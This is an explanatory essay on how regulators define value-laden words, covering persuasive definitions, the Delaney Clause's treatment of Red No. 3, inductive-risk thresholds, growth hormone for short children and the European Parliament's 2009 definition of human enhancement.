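# Defining human enhancement, safety, alignment and dangerous capability for regulation

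## How a definition can describe and judge at the same time

A legal definition settles what a rule covers, but regulators of human enhancement (roughly, the use of medicine or technology to raise human abilities) and of artificial intelligence (AI) have to define many words that people ordinarily use to praise or warn. Calling a drug an "enhancement" suggests that it makes someone better. People call a product "safe" when they think others may use it without much worry, and an AI system "aligned" when it behaves as it should. In AI policy, a "dangerous capability" is an ability of a model that could contribute to severe harm. Whoever defines such a word for a statute or a company policy has to decide what it covers and what to do with the approval or disapproval it already carries.

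Suppose a rule requires a licence for any drug that "improves" human memory, and a company submits a pill. In trials, healthy adults who take it score ten per cent higher on a standard memory test and report that embarrassing episodes stay vivid for longer. Two officials accept all these results. One concludes that the pill improves memory because people who take it remember more. The other thinks that a good memory lets some things fade, so the pill makes memory worse and needs no licence. Further trials would not settle this, because the officials agree on the facts and disagree about what makes a memory good. The drafters left that question to whoever applies the rule.

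If the drafters had written "raises scores on the standard test by five per cent or more in healthy adults", both officials would have given the same answer, whatever each thought of the pill.

### Describing, judging and prescribing

The reworded condition is a descriptive criterion because people who disagree about whether a thing is good could still check the condition in the same way. "Improves" is an evaluative criterion because nobody can apply it without judging something good, bad, better or worse. A prescriptive statement concerns what someone ought to do, for example "no pharmacy may sell the pill without a licence". "Normative" covers anything evaluative or prescriptive, including both "this pill is bad for people" and "pharmacies must not sell it". Evaluation and prescription often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A legislature may consider smoking bad and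 still allow it, and it may order everyone to drive on the right without thinking the left any worse.

The line between descriptive and evaluative words is less clear than these examples suggest. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Pekka Väyrynen classes "square", "gold" and "unequal in income" as descriptive and "good", "wrong" and "ought" as evaluative, but he doubts that anyone can define the difference in a way that all philosophical camps would accept. The best neutral method may be to make a long list of the words that most people would place on the "is" side of the is-ought distinction and count everything else as evaluative. Even then, a word like "honest" may have no clear place. The practical test for a regulator is whether opponents could check the condition in the same way. That test needs no theory of value, though it too will leave some words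 in doubt.

### Thick concepts and persuasive definitions

Some words describe and evaluate at once. The philosopher Bernard Williams called the concepts they express "thick" in his 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* lists treachery, brutality and courage among his examples. "Thin" concepts, such as good and bad, evaluate with little or no description. Väyrynen illustrates the contrast with "selfish". Calling an act selfish normally criticizes it, but a selfish act must also involve putting oneself ahead of others to some significant degree, so many bad acts are not selfish. Williams held that whether a thick concept applies depends on how the world is, and that if it does apply, that often gives someone a reason to act. "Unsafe" fits this pattern. Whether a bridge is unsafe depends partly on the state of its cables,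 and an engineer who accepts that it is unsafe has a reason to close it.

Philosophers dispute whether a thick concept splits into a description and a separate judgement. A related dispute, over whether a description can commit a person to a verdict, bears more directly on drafting. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who grants that a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude. If she was right, the judgement follows from a plain description through the meaning of "rude" alone. Critics, following R. M. Hare, point to words whose judgement many people reject. A person can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display without condemning it, so the description does not commit them to the condemnation in "lewd". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry leaves open whether this defeats Foot, since someone who accepts the description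 but avoids the word may be like a person who agrees that a fruit is a dried plum but refuses to call it a prune. On either view, a reader can accept every condition in a definition and still object to the verdict that comes with the defined word.

A speaker can exploit this by using what the American philosopher Charles Stevenson, in 1938, called a "persuasive definition". As Aberdein (1998) explains in *Persuasive Definition*, the speaker gives a familiar word a new factual meaning and leaves its praise or blame roughly as it was. ICAR's *Definition (4)* reports Stevenson's own example, in which two people discuss a mutual friend. One says the friend lacks culture, pointing to his poor education, clumsy conversation and lack of literary references. The other points to his imagination, sensitivity and originality, and replies that he has a far deeper culture than many better-schooled people.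 The second speaker has applied the word to different traits but kept the admiration. Aberdein also quotes a novel by Aldous Huxley in which a character mocks the brewers' trade papers for praising a "true temperance" that consists of claret at every meal and three double whiskies after dinner.

Some definitions of this kind are acceptable. Aberdein's example is Gandhi's remark that a victory is real only if the defeated side does not hate the victor. It is harder to say what separates Gandhi's definition from the brewers'. The philosopher Keith Burgess-Jackson proposed that a speaker with a serious theory may use it to classify a word's borderline cases, but may not exclude a case that clearly falls under the word or include one that clearly does not. Aberdein objects that this rule permits almost any definition, because a new theory of a word creates new borderline cases, which the theorist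 can then claim the right to settle. His own test is openness. He considers a definition legitimate if the person offering it makes clear which theory it depends on and gives a reason for attaching the new sense to the old word, so that even listeners who reject the theory understand what was said.

Aberdein's test also applies well to government. In his 1988 campaign, George H. W. Bush promised "no net loss" of American wetlands. The Christian Science Monitor's *Wetlands Squishiness* describes how several federal agencies, each with its own definition of a wetland, published a single manual in 1989 for deciding what counted as one. Business and farming groups attacked the manual because they expected it to enlarge the protected area. What the pledge protected depended on the manual's definition. A government could keep the promise by narrowing that definition while developers bulldozed the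 land it no longer covered, and voters who heard only the slogan would not know.

### What a statute does to a word

A dictionary definition reports how people use a word, so it can be wrong. A statutory definition is stipulative, meaning that it fixes what a word will mean in one text, whatever the word means elsewhere. Common usage can't refute a stipulation, though people can still object that it is confusing or unwise. A statutory definition also has legal consequences. A bad definition of "vehicle" in a dictionary misinforms readers, but in a traffic law it can get a cyclist fined.

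The word "unsafe" in American food law is an unusually clear example. On January 15, 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it was revoking its authorization of Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye used in sweets, cakes and some medicines. It acted under the Delaney Clause, a 1960 provision that forbids it to authorize a colour additive that induces cancer in humans or animals (FDA, 2025). A petition had cited two studies in which male rats developed cancer after high doses. The FDA accepted the studies, but stated that the dye causes cancer in those rats through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans, that people typically consume far less of it, and that the available science does not support claims of a risk to people. According to Venable's *Red Dye No. 3 Ban at FDA and What's Next* (2025), the finding made the dye "unsafe" as a matter of law, although the agency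 believed that the dye met the required safety standard. DLA Piper's *FDA bans Red Dye No. 3 under the Delaney Clause* (2025) adds that the prohibition applies even when the risk to humans is low or absent.

The clause ties "unsafe" to a factual condition, as the test score did for "improves", so two FDA scientists with opposite views of the dye would have to reach the same legal result. But this makes the legal meaning of the word differ from the ordinary one. A shopper who learns that the dye is legally unsafe will probably take this as news about her health, though by the agency's own account it isn't. The structure is close to Stevenson's, because an old word of blame is given a new factual condition. Yet the clause passes Aberdein's test of openness only for people who read it, since they can see the condition in the text, and not for those who see only the word "unsafe".

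The decision about Red No. 3 still involved a value judgement. Under the clause, nobody weighs a tiny risk against cheaper or prettier food, and refusing to weigh them is a choice about what matters. Congress stated that judgement in the text of a law, where critics can find it and campaign to change it. A value judgement is hidden when the person who makes it presents it, or even experiences it, as a reading of the facts. The official who licensed the memory pill would probably write "the trials show that the pill improves memory" without noticing that the trials showed only higher scores, less sleep and more vivid memories of embarrassments. Hidden judgements need not be worse than stated ones, and hers may be sensible. But nobody can argue with a judgement they cannot see, and an official who does not know she made one has no reason to make the next one consistently.

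### Why a number can carry a value judgement

Drafters can avoid some value judgments by using numbers, but there is an argument from the philosophy of science that they cannot avoid all of them. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argues that because no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People demand much more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, even though the statistics may be identical, because a mistake about the drug is morally more serious.

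The philosopher Carl Hempel later named the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk", and he treated rules for accepting hypotheses as a kind of decision rule, such as the rule of choosing the option with the best expected outcome. A little algebra shows what follows for a legal category. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence, that a chemical is harmful. Let *I* be the cost of wrongly including a harmless chemical on a list of harmful ones, and *E* the cost of wrongly excluding a harmful one, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Listing the chemical then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *I*, and leaving it off has an expected cost of *p* × *E*. Listing is the cheaper option whenever

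*p* > *I* / (*I* + *E*).

If missing a harmful chemical is as bad as listing a harmless one, the threshold for listing a chemical is a 50 per cent chance that it is harmful. If missing a harmful one is nineteen times as bad, the threshold is 5 per cent. A regulator who minimizes expected loss and writes "5 per cent" into a rule is therefore treating one missed harmful chemical as being as bad as nineteen harmless ones listed, even if no one thought of it that way.

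Rudner expected the objection that scientists should report only how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether that is enough. He replied that to report a probability of *p* is itself to accept the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, so scientists must still judge whether the evidence is sufficient. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics were right to fault this argument, but gives a new argument for Rudner's conclusion as it applies to scientists who advise governments. The objection matters less in regulation because, even if a laboratory reports only a probability, a regulator must still decide whether to list the chemical.

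Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) applies the argument to the laboratory work behind such rules. Her example is dioxins, industrial pollutants that toxicologists test on rats. Control animals get cancer too, so researchers must decide how large an excess of tumours among the dosed animals counts as a real effect. For a given experiment, a stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false positives (effects that are not there) but more false negatives (effects that the study misses). False positives generally lead to overregulation, which costs industry money, and false negatives to underregulation, which harms public health. Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

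Even counting tumours involved a choice. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a dioxin study that regulators came to rely on. Pathologists re-examined the same slides of female rat livers in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and each time they counted a different number of rats with tumours. The seven experts in 1990 could not agree on how to classify what they saw, so they voted, and called it a consensus when four concurred. Maine relaxed its dioxin rule after that reading. For most slides, "has a liver tumour" is a clear example of a descriptive criterion. For the borderline slides, a pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless risks the public's health, while calling them all malignant risks imposing needless costs. Douglas points out that hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because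 livers from the two higher dose groups showed visible signs of poisoning.

Douglas insists that wanting a result is no evidence for it, so values may not settle what the slides show. They enter only when scientists weigh the consequences of error where the evidence is uncertain. Some philosophers, including Ernan McMullin, would leave even that weighing to the people who apply the science. Douglas answers that those people never see most of the choices, since the tumour count that reaches a ministry doesn't show which slides were doubtful.

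A legal line usually also settles how much harm is too much, which remains a question even when everyone knows the size of the risk. For chemicals that damage DNA, American regulators assume that every dose carries some risk of cancer and that smaller doses carry less. Douglas reports that, at the time of her paper, they set the limit at a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. If 100 million people lived with exactly that risk, about 100 would develop a cancer from the chemical. Biologists can work out how the risk changes with dose, but their findings cannot determine whether 100 cancers are tolerable and 1,000 are not. Rudner advised making such judgements deliberately, since leaving them to intuition or habit puts part of the method out of anyone's control.

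### Four questions for reading a definition

Readers of a legal or policy definition can start by asking which of its words express a value judgment. "Improves" clearly does. But officials applying the word "unsafe" in the Delaney Clause check only whether a substance causes cancer, even though the word sounds evaluative.

A definition of improvement also depends on its baseline, the state the rule uses for comparison. Suppose the memory pill restores ordinary memory to a patient with early dementia. Her memory is now much better than it was last month, but no better than normal. A student who takes the same pill before an exam ends up with a memory that is both better than before and better than normal. If a rule about "improvement" names no baseline, officials can choose one and so decide what counts as an improvement.

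The next question is who set the threshold, the point on a scale at which a consequence begins, and why they put it there. A legislature, a committee of experts or a company with products to sell may have chosen it, or nobody in particular, as when one agency copies a figure from another. It also helps to ask whether the scale measures what the rule is about or a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. Tumours in rats are a proxy for danger to people, and the FDA thought them a poor one in the case of Red No. 3.

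The last question is what follows once the word applies. The Delaney Clause imposes a ban, but a different law could require a printed warning or a report for the same finding. The consequence affects where the line should fall because it changes how much harm a mistaken inclusion does. A needless warning label on a harmless dye costs its maker far less than a needless ban. A drafter who copies a threshold from a labelling rule into a prohibition therefore strikes a different balance between wrongly including things and wrongly leaving them out, even though the number is the same.

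## Growth hormone and the line between treatment and enhancement

Since the 1980s, growth hormone has presented doctors and regulators with a real case much like the memory pill. The pituitary gland releases the hormone, which drives growth in childhood. Doctors first gave it to a patient in 1958, but for the next 25 years they could get it only from corpses, so it was scarce. A synthetic version became available in 1985, and doctors could then consider it for short children whose glands already made enough.

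In 1990 two American paediatricians, David Allen and Norman Fost, compared two boys with the same predicted adult height, one who lacks growth hormone and one who makes a normal amount but is short because his parents are. An article in The New Atlantis retells the comparison and calls the first boy Nate and the second Carl. Neither chose to be short, and both can expect the same taunts at school and the same trouble finding dates. On the usual view, though, the hormone is a treatment for Nate and an enhancement for Carl.

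Clinics see such pairs. *Differences in Response to Recombinant Growth Hormone Therapy on Height Gain* compares 36 children who had a growth hormone deficiency with 19 who had "idiopathic short stature", meaning they were very short without a known cause. The two groups averaged 125.3 and 125.5 centimetres at the first visit, and 134.2 and 134.0 after a year of injections. One year of data on 55 children cannot show how tall either group will end up, but a doctor could not tell from those heights which children were receiving treatment and which enhancement.

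The label "enhancement" matters because policymakers use it to mark where medicine's obligations end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) explains that, on this view, patients cannot demand an enhancement from their doctors, insurers may fairly refuse to pay for one, and a doctor who provides one has to justify it. In this debate, "enhancement" usually means a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what is necessary to restore or sustain health. The label's role in policy is odd because it counts against interventions that do some good by definition, whereas calling a treatment "futile" is a reason to stop because the treatment does no good.

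Whether an intervention is a treatment or an enhancement also depends on how someone uses it. Ankle surgery is a treatment for an injured cyclist and an enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive edge. A regulator therefore can't draw up a list of enhancement drugs, since a doctor could give either boy the same growth hormone.

### Three ways of drawing the line

One option is to let doctors decide what counts as treatment. On what philosophers call the professional domain account, a treatment is anything the profession endorses in its standards of care, and an enhancement is anything it declares to be outside its work. An insurance clerk could apply this definition by looking up the guidelines. But doctors disagree about what medicine is for, and the profession has often expanded its work by redefining problems as medical. Religion & Ethics NewsWeekly (2007) quoted a Washington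 specialist, Paul Kaplowitz, who told the families of healthy short children that growth hormone was not appropriate for them. Other specialists prescribed it. If each doctor may set the boundary, Carl's injections would count as treatment at one clinic and enhancement at another.

Doctors don't draw the line alone either. Allen (2017), in *Growth Promotion Ethics and the Challenge to Resist Cosmetic Endocrinology*, writes that industry led the expansion of growth hormone to new groups of children and that the paediatric endocrinologists who prescribe it made the expansion possible. The clerk's neutral check would then relay a judgement that came partly from companies that sell the hormone.

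The disease-based account counts an intervention as treatment if it addresses a diagnosed disease, and as enhancement if it changes a healthy trait. This fits much of what doctors and insurers already do, and it gives the expected answer for Nate and Carl. But people can invent diseases to justify the interventions they want to provide. "Idiopathic short stature" sounds like a diagnosis, though it means little more than that a child is very short for no known reason.

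Even Nate's diagnosis may be less certain than it looks. Doctors test for a deficiency by giving a child a substance that stimulates the pituitary gland and measuring the peak level of growth hormone in the blood. By convention, a peak above 10 nanograms per millilitre suggests that the gland makes enough, but specialists dispute what the test can show, especially when the peak is between 5 and 10. Allen does not question severe deficiency, which usually comes with other signs such as low blood sugar or visible malformations. But many treated children have an "isolated" deficiency, meaning they are short but otherwise healthy, and only a low test result distinguishes them from children with idiopathic short stature. Most children diagnosed with isolated deficiency secrete normal amounts of the hormone once puberty begins. Raymond Hintz, who led a long trial of the hormone in children without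 a deficiency, says in *Who should receive hormone therapy?* that the line doctors draw "isn't always the right line", because some children beyond it may also benefit.

The disease-based account also has a practical problem. Most drugs that could enhance people will first reach the market as treatments for disease. Once a regulator has approved a memory drug for dementia, American doctors may prescribe it "off-label", for a purpose the regulator never assessed. A rule that checks for a disease only at the point of approval would not stop a student from getting the drug before an exam.

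On the normal function account, a healthy person can do what other people of the same age and sex can do, and medicine should restore those who have fallen below that level. The standard objection is that almost everyone accepts vaccination as part of medicine, yet it looks like an enhancement because it strengthens the body's resistance before anything has gone wrong, sometimes beyond what is normal for the species. A defender can reply that vaccines prevent a later fall below normal, much as the disease-based account can include them because they respond to a recognizable disease. But this reply changes the test, because it allows medicine to raise the body above normal to avert a loss. The defender must then say which losses count, and the parents of a very short boy may think that a lifetime of disadvantage is one of them.

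Assistive devices raise a different problem. A powered wheelchair can take its user further than most people can walk. The *Human Enhancement* entry asks whether its designers should make it slow down and stop when a walker would tire, so that it does not "enhance" anyone. Few people would want that, which suggests that medicine and technology shouldn't always be limited to providing normal human performance.

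### Is "normal" a description?

In the 1970s the philosopher Christopher Boorse gave the normal function account its best-known theoretical basis. He defined the function of an organ or process as its typical contribution to survival and reproduction within a reference class, meaning members of a species of the same sex and age group. A disease is an internal state that reduces a function below its typical efficiency, and health is the absence of disease. Boorse meant these definitions to be value-free, so a biologist could determine who was ill without thinking survival worthwhile. On his account Nate has a disease because his pituitary gland underperforms, while Carl is healthy, however short he is, because his gland functions normally.

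Norman Daniels, a philosopher of health care, added a moral argument to this biology. A paper of the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government, quotes his view of disease and disability as "departures from species-typical normal functional organization or functioning". Disease narrows a person's opportunities. Daniels drew on John Rawls's theory of justice, which requires fair equality of opportunity, and concluded that a just society owes its members care for disease. This duty doesn't cover misfortunes that aren't diseases. Allen summarizes the goal as helping people to be "normal competitors, not equal competitors".

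For Daniels, medical need depends on the cause of a condition, not on how much the person suffers. In an example from *Ethical issues in enhancement*, reconstruction after a woman has lost a breast may be medically necessary, but enlarging a healthy breast is not, however distressed either woman is. By the same reasoning, Nate has a medical claim to growth hormone and Carl does not.

The combination relies on Boorse for description and Daniels for judgement, so its success depends on the description being as neutral as Boorse intended. One difficulty is the choice of reference class. Carl is extremely short compared with all boys of his age, but he may be average compared with the sons of equally short parents. A biologist can calculate either figure, but someone still has to choose which comparison a health service should use. The same problem arises with age, since an old man's failing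 memory is normal among eighty-year-olds but a steep decline by the standard of adults in general.

Because functions vary by degree, someone must also decide how far below typical a function has to fall before it counts as a disease. DRZE's *Definitions of enhancement* says that a statistical norm can be measured and allows an objective distinction, but that deciding what is normal still involves value judgements, particularly for complex mental abilities. Hofmann (2017), in *Limits to human enhancement*, reports that some critics think any such cut-off reflects an idea of the good life, while defenders answer that the thresholds have nothing to do with human values. The defenders have a point about biology, because a textbook could place the line anywhere without harming anyone. But once an insurer pays for children on one side of the line and refuses those on the other, its position determines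 who bears the consequences of mistakes.

Hofmann also relates a thought experiment in which the ozone layer thins and white people suffer more skin cancer than black people. Their skin might then be a disability even though it functions exactly as is typical for them. Boorse's defenders reply that the increased radiation is not typical of the human environment. Boorse himself could easily accept the example, because he never claimed that normal functioning is good for people. It matters more for Daniels, who needs normal functioning to be a reasonable guide to opportunity. Carl's case suggests that it sometimes isn't, since both boys may lose the same opportunities through being short, although only one has a disease.

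Ray (2013), in *Justice in health care*, takes this as a reason to doubt that the distinction between treatment and enhancement can settle anything about justice on its own. Anyone who uses it to decide who deserves care has already made normative assumptions about disease, proper functioning and the role of medicine, and she argues that the moral conclusion depends on those assumptions. She considers it arbitrary to rank one child behind another when both live with the same problem. Some philosophers, including Jerome Wakefield, prefer to make the value judgement an explicit part of the definition of disorder, which then requires both a dysfunction and a harm.

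### The 2003 approval

In 2003 the FDA approved growth hormone for very short children who had no hormone deficiency. According to Popular Science's *My Little Brother on Drugs* (2004), the ruling made the brand Humatrope available to 400,000 American children. It covered boys whom doctors expected to grow no taller than 5 feet 3 inches and girls no taller than 4 feet 11, the shortest 1.2 per cent. Allen writes that such approvals supported the idea that the cause of shortness is morally irrelevant, because all the children have the same complaint.

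The cut-off is usually written as 2.25 standard deviations below the mean for a child's age and sex. (The standard deviation measures how widely heights spread around their average.) Let *h* be a child's height, *μ* the mean and *σ* the standard deviation. The child falls below the line when

(*h* − *μ*) / *σ* < −2.25.

The heights of people of the same age and sex roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. In any normal distribution, about 1.2 per cent of cases lie more than 2.25 standard deviations below the mean.

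Suppose that men average 176 centimetres with a standard deviation of 7. The line is then 176 − (2.25 × 7), or about 160 centimetres (5 feet 3). If better food made every man 10 centimetres taller, the mean would rise to 186 and the line to about 170. A man of 168 centimetres, well above the old line, would fall below the new one, and about 12 men in 1,000 would still count as too short. This assumes that doctors keep their growth charts up to date. With an old chart, the share would shrink as people got taller, but doctors would then be comparing children with an earlier generation.

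A line of this kind is a descriptive criterion because it depends only on a child's height relative to other children, not on any particular hardship. Allen mentions adults who are so short that they need special accommodations to drive or reach shelves. A rule based on that difficulty would cover fewer people if people grew taller or carmakers changed the pedals, but a rule covering the shortest 1.2 per cent would always include some children, whatever the average height.

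By approving the hormone for these children, the FDA also judged that being this short, whatever the cause, can justify years of injections. The distribution of heights gives no reason to set the cutoff at 2.25 standard deviations rather than some other number. A cutoff of 2 standard deviations would include 2.3 per cent of children and raise the number eligible from 400,000 to roughly 750,000. The right cutoff depends on how bad it is to be short, how much the hormone helps and how much risk a healthy child should run for that help.

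The published trials show a modest effect on height. *HGH Therapy in Normal but Short Children* (1999) summarizes a study by Hintz and colleagues of 121 children without growth hormone deficiency, who were treated for two to ten years. All were below the third percentile for height at the start. On average, the boys ended up 5 centimetres taller than their predicted adult height and the girls 5.9 centimetres taller, but they were still short. Comparing children with their predicted heights gives weaker evidence than comparing them with similar children who received a placebo. Sotos and Tokar (2014), in *Growth hormone significantly increases the adult height of children*, put the usual gain at less than 4 centimetres, although a few studies at higher doses found gains of 7 or 8.

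Height is itself a proxy for well-being, since parents seek the hormone mainly because they expect a taller child to have an easier life. The evidence for this benefit is weaker still. Allen reports that most research finds no more psychological problems among short young people than among others, even though other children tease them. The studies of treated children are few and small, and most are at high risk of bias, but they show that the hormone doesn't predictably improve well-being, even when it adds height. Allen suspects that specialists were misled by early studies of children with severe deficiencies and by the anxious families who came to their clinics. He still thinks that some children are short enough to need treatment.

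The approval also left open when treatment should stop. Allen (2005), in *Treating Short Stature with Growth Hormone, Commentary 2*, asks at what height treatment becomes enhancement. He wrote in 2017 that children usually continue until their bones stop growing or until the family and doctor are satisfied, and that the last 1 to 3 per cent of potential height adds about 20 per cent to the total cost. He proposes to stop paying for treatment once a child reaches the lower part of the normal adult range, whatever the diagnosis, and to let families buy more.

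One of his cases involves short twin boys, the smaller of whom received the hormone. By the start of puberty he had overtaken his brother, and the parents began to worry about the untreated twin. Treatment can also leave other children at a disadvantage, though less visibly, because much of the advantage of height comes from being taller than others. The philosopher Michael Sandel warned in the *Religion & Ethics NewsWeekly* report of a "hormonal arms race" with no end. A cut-off that moves with the average would not stop this race, because some children will always be the shortest.

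FDA approval of a drug does not oblige anyone to pay for it. *The Elusive Line Between Enhancement and Therapy* (Colleton, 2008) shows that American insurers and state programmes mostly decide what to cover by asking whether a service is "medically necessary", and seldom use the word "enhancement". One Massachusetts definition covers services that can be expected to relieve conditions that cause "suffering or pain" or "physical deformity or malfunction", among other things, if no cheaper service would work as well. Nate qualifies under "malfunction". Carl might qualify under "suffering" if his classmates make him miserable, unless an official decides that counselling would help as much for less money. The definition includes both Daniels's concern with causes and the rival concern with how a person's life goes, without ranking them.

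### Defining enhancement by well-being

Some philosophers define enhancement in a way that doesn't depend on whether Carl is ill. In a 2011 chapter, Julian Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane defined an enhancement as any state of a person's biology or psychology that raises the chance of leading a good life in the relevant circumstances. As Hirsch (2025) explains in *Well-being and enhancement*, they distinguish this "welfarist" account from "functional enhancement", which improves a single capacity such as sight or intelligence. A functional improvement counts as a human enhancement only if it is likely to make the person's life go better.

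They drop the line between treatment and enhancement because, they argue, health matters to people for what it does for their lives, and things other than disease can damage a life just as badly. Medical treatment becomes one kind of enhancement, usually an especially valuable kind, but it need not always come first. They compare a ten-point IQ gain for many people who score between 70 and 80 with the same gain for a few people who score 60. They think the first option would add more well-being overall, even though it isn't medical treatment. Losing an ability can also be an enhancement, as when duller hearing helps someone who has to live with constant noise.

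Under the welfarist account, the cause of a boy's shortness no longer matters in itself. For both Nate and Carl, growth hormone injections are an enhancement only if they improve the boy's prospects of a good life, and an extra 5 centimetres does not show that they do. If Allen's reading of the evidence is right, a doctor could make many healthy short children taller without enhancing them.

Critics object that the account makes enhancement good by definition. DRZE reports the complaint that this settles whether enhancement is permissible before anyone can ask. Someone who believes that a drug sharpens a student's memory but makes her life worse could no longer call it a harmful enhancement. Its authors accept that their definition is "inherently normative" but deny that it implies permission, because an enhancement that is good for one person may be unfair or harmful to others, which can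 outweigh the benefit. In the terms used here, the definition is evaluative but not prescriptive. They also state the theory of value behind it, so it passes Aberdein's test of openness.

Hazem Zohny, who has defended the account in several papers, goes further and treats it only as a definition, with no implications for what to permit. Hirsch doubts that he keeps to this. Zohny also writes that the choice between seeing enhancements as mere excess and seeing them as contributions to well-being will significantly affect how governments regulate them, and that we can use the account to decide when to fund an enhancement ahead of a therapy. Hirsch's criticism seems fair. A definition can be logically separate from a policy and still make people more likely to accept the policy, and Zohny appears to count on that effect.

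Hirsch's more serious objection is that the welfarist account does not define well-being. Different interventions will count as enhancements depending on whether well-being consists of pleasure or of getting what one wants. If it depends on a person's own attitudes, no one can tell whether a drug is an enhancement without asking the person who would take it. An agency that approves drugs for hundreds of thousands of people cannot work that way. The account was meant to avoid the vagueness of "health" and "disease", but "a good life" is at least as hard to define. A 2009 study for the European Parliament declined to adopt either the medical line or the welfarist definition.

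Hirsch would keep well-being as a standard for judging interventions but would not use it to define enhancement. She borrows a distinction from the philosopher Dan Brock between "primary functions", such as working organs or the ability to communicate, which are valuable in almost any life, and "agent-specific functions", which matter only for particular plans. Arthritis in the fingers would hamper a pianist at the keyboard and in everyday life, whereas a lack of perfect pitch need not stop her from being an excellent musician. Treatments for disease protect primary functions more often than enhancements do. For Hirsch, this explains why the line between treatment and enhancement still tracks something that matters, even though nobody can draw it sharply, and it gives a health service with limited money a reason to put most treatments first. The distinction doesn't settle Carl's case unless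 someone first decides how fundamental height is to a good life.

### When "more" stands in for "better"

Hofmann thinks that much of this search for an outer limit is unnecessary. He considers nature, therapy and disease as possible limits on enhancement and finds none decisive, although he thinks a biological concept of disease holds up best. He then asks the people who promote enhancement to be clearer themselves. Drawing on the historian Michael Bess, he argues that they keep confusing "more", a quantity, with "better", a judgement. For example, they infer that raising IQ would improve humanity because people with higher IQs tend to have better jobs and eat healthier food. They argue the same way about longer lives and stronger bodies.

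The welfarists saw part of this problem, so they allow that less can be better, as with hearing in a noisy place. Hofmann replies that adding "less" to "more" still leaves "better" undefined. He also objects to measuring improvement by individual well-being, because what is best for one person may be worse for a group. Height illustrates this. Bess's *Debates Over the Definition of "Enhancement"* distinguishes enhancements that mainly give people an edge over others from those that benefit them compared with their own earlier condition, as when someone taking Prozac feels more peaceful than before. Extra height is largely of the first kind, so a programme that gave every child 5 more centimetres would cancel much of the benefit each family hoped for.

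Hofmann would instead require anyone who proposes an enhancement to state what it will improve and to provide evidence that it will. He would allow enhancements that meet this requirement and limit the others. Supporters of enhancement often accuse their opponents of a bias towards the status quo. Hofmann answers that people who promise an improvement should have to show one, and that favouring change for its own sake is also a bias.

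Growth hormone would have had difficulty meeting this standard. Public Citizen's *CNN Program on Use of Growth Hormone for Normal Small Children* quotes a British paediatrician, D. G. Gill, who asked whether making small normal children bigger also makes them better, and who found no evidence of a psychological benefit. Researchers answered the question about size in trials because height is easy to measure. Under Hofmann's requirement, the manufacturer would have had to name a benefit to the children's lives and test for it. The regulator would still have had to judge whether the benefit was real and large enough, and people who disagree about the value of being tall would not all agree on that.

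## The European Parliament's 2009 definition of human enhancement

Each account in the growth hormone debate relies on a contested idea, such as disease, normal function or a good life. Seven researchers tried to write a definition for the European Parliament that policymakers could use without settling what any of these ideas means. *Human Enhancement* (Coenen, Schuijff, Smits and colleagues, 2009) defines enhancement as a modification "aimed at improving individual human performance" through "science-based or technology-based interventions in the human body".

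The European Parliament's 2009 concept of human enhancement had to meet four requirements. It should not cover every form of therapy, although it has to include treatments that leave patients performing better than they did before they fell ill. It should not rest on ideas of normality, disability or health under which people born with certain characteristics count as defective. It should exclude education, exercise, ordinary tools and food, even though these can improve performance. Finally, it should concern individuals, not hopes of improving the species or humanity.

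Some of these requirements are value choices. The one about people born with certain characteristics protects them from an insulting label, and the authors say openly that they chose their definition partly for "politically pragmatic reasons". The definition can still be descriptive. A town council may choose a speed limit because it cares about children, but a police officer can check it with a radar gun without sharing that concern.

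### The definition, phrase by phrase

The words "aimed at improving" make an intervention count as enhancement because of its purpose, whether or not it works. A student who takes a useless memory pill before an exam has used a "non-effective" enhancement technology, in the study's terms. An official can apply this part of the definition without approving of the change, because she needs to know only that somebody wanted it as an improvement. For example, when people alter their bodies to look "monstrous", most people would see no improvement, but the technology still counts as effective in the study if it achieves what the person wanted.

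Elsewhere the 2009 study calls a technology effective if the improvement is real at least in the eyes of the enhanced person, practitioners and the person's immediate society. This test involves a value judgement, although the study denies it. The judgement is made by the people whose opinions an official reports when applying the test, and the test gives no clear answer when those people disagree. The definition also leaves open whose aim matters. An army that gives a pilot a stimulant wants the mission to succeed, while the pilot may just want to stay awake and get home.

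The word "individual" separates what a technology does from what its promoters hope for. The authors distinguish three goals in the debate: improving a person's functions, improving the species biologically and making humanity better as a whole. They thought they could assess existing drugs and implants realistically only if they first set the grander hopes aside. When they explain this choice, they go further and limit enhancement to interventions with the "sole aim" of improving an individual. Taken literally, this would exclude the pilot's stimulant, although they discuss military drug use as enhancement at some length.

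Applying the word "performance" can require a value judgement, even though it seems to be the most descriptive word in the definition because scientists can test it. The study reports some evidence that amphetamines improve memory only in people with below-average working memory, and may even impair good working memory. It also found no consistent evidence that modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, helps well-rested healthy adults. People who disagree about whether students should take such drugs could accept both findings. But the study also classifies cosmetic surgery as enhancement, yet omits appearance from its survey of technologies because a change in looks improves performance only indirectly, if at all. Cosmetic surgery fits the definition only if "performance" includes looking better, which requires a judgement about beauty.

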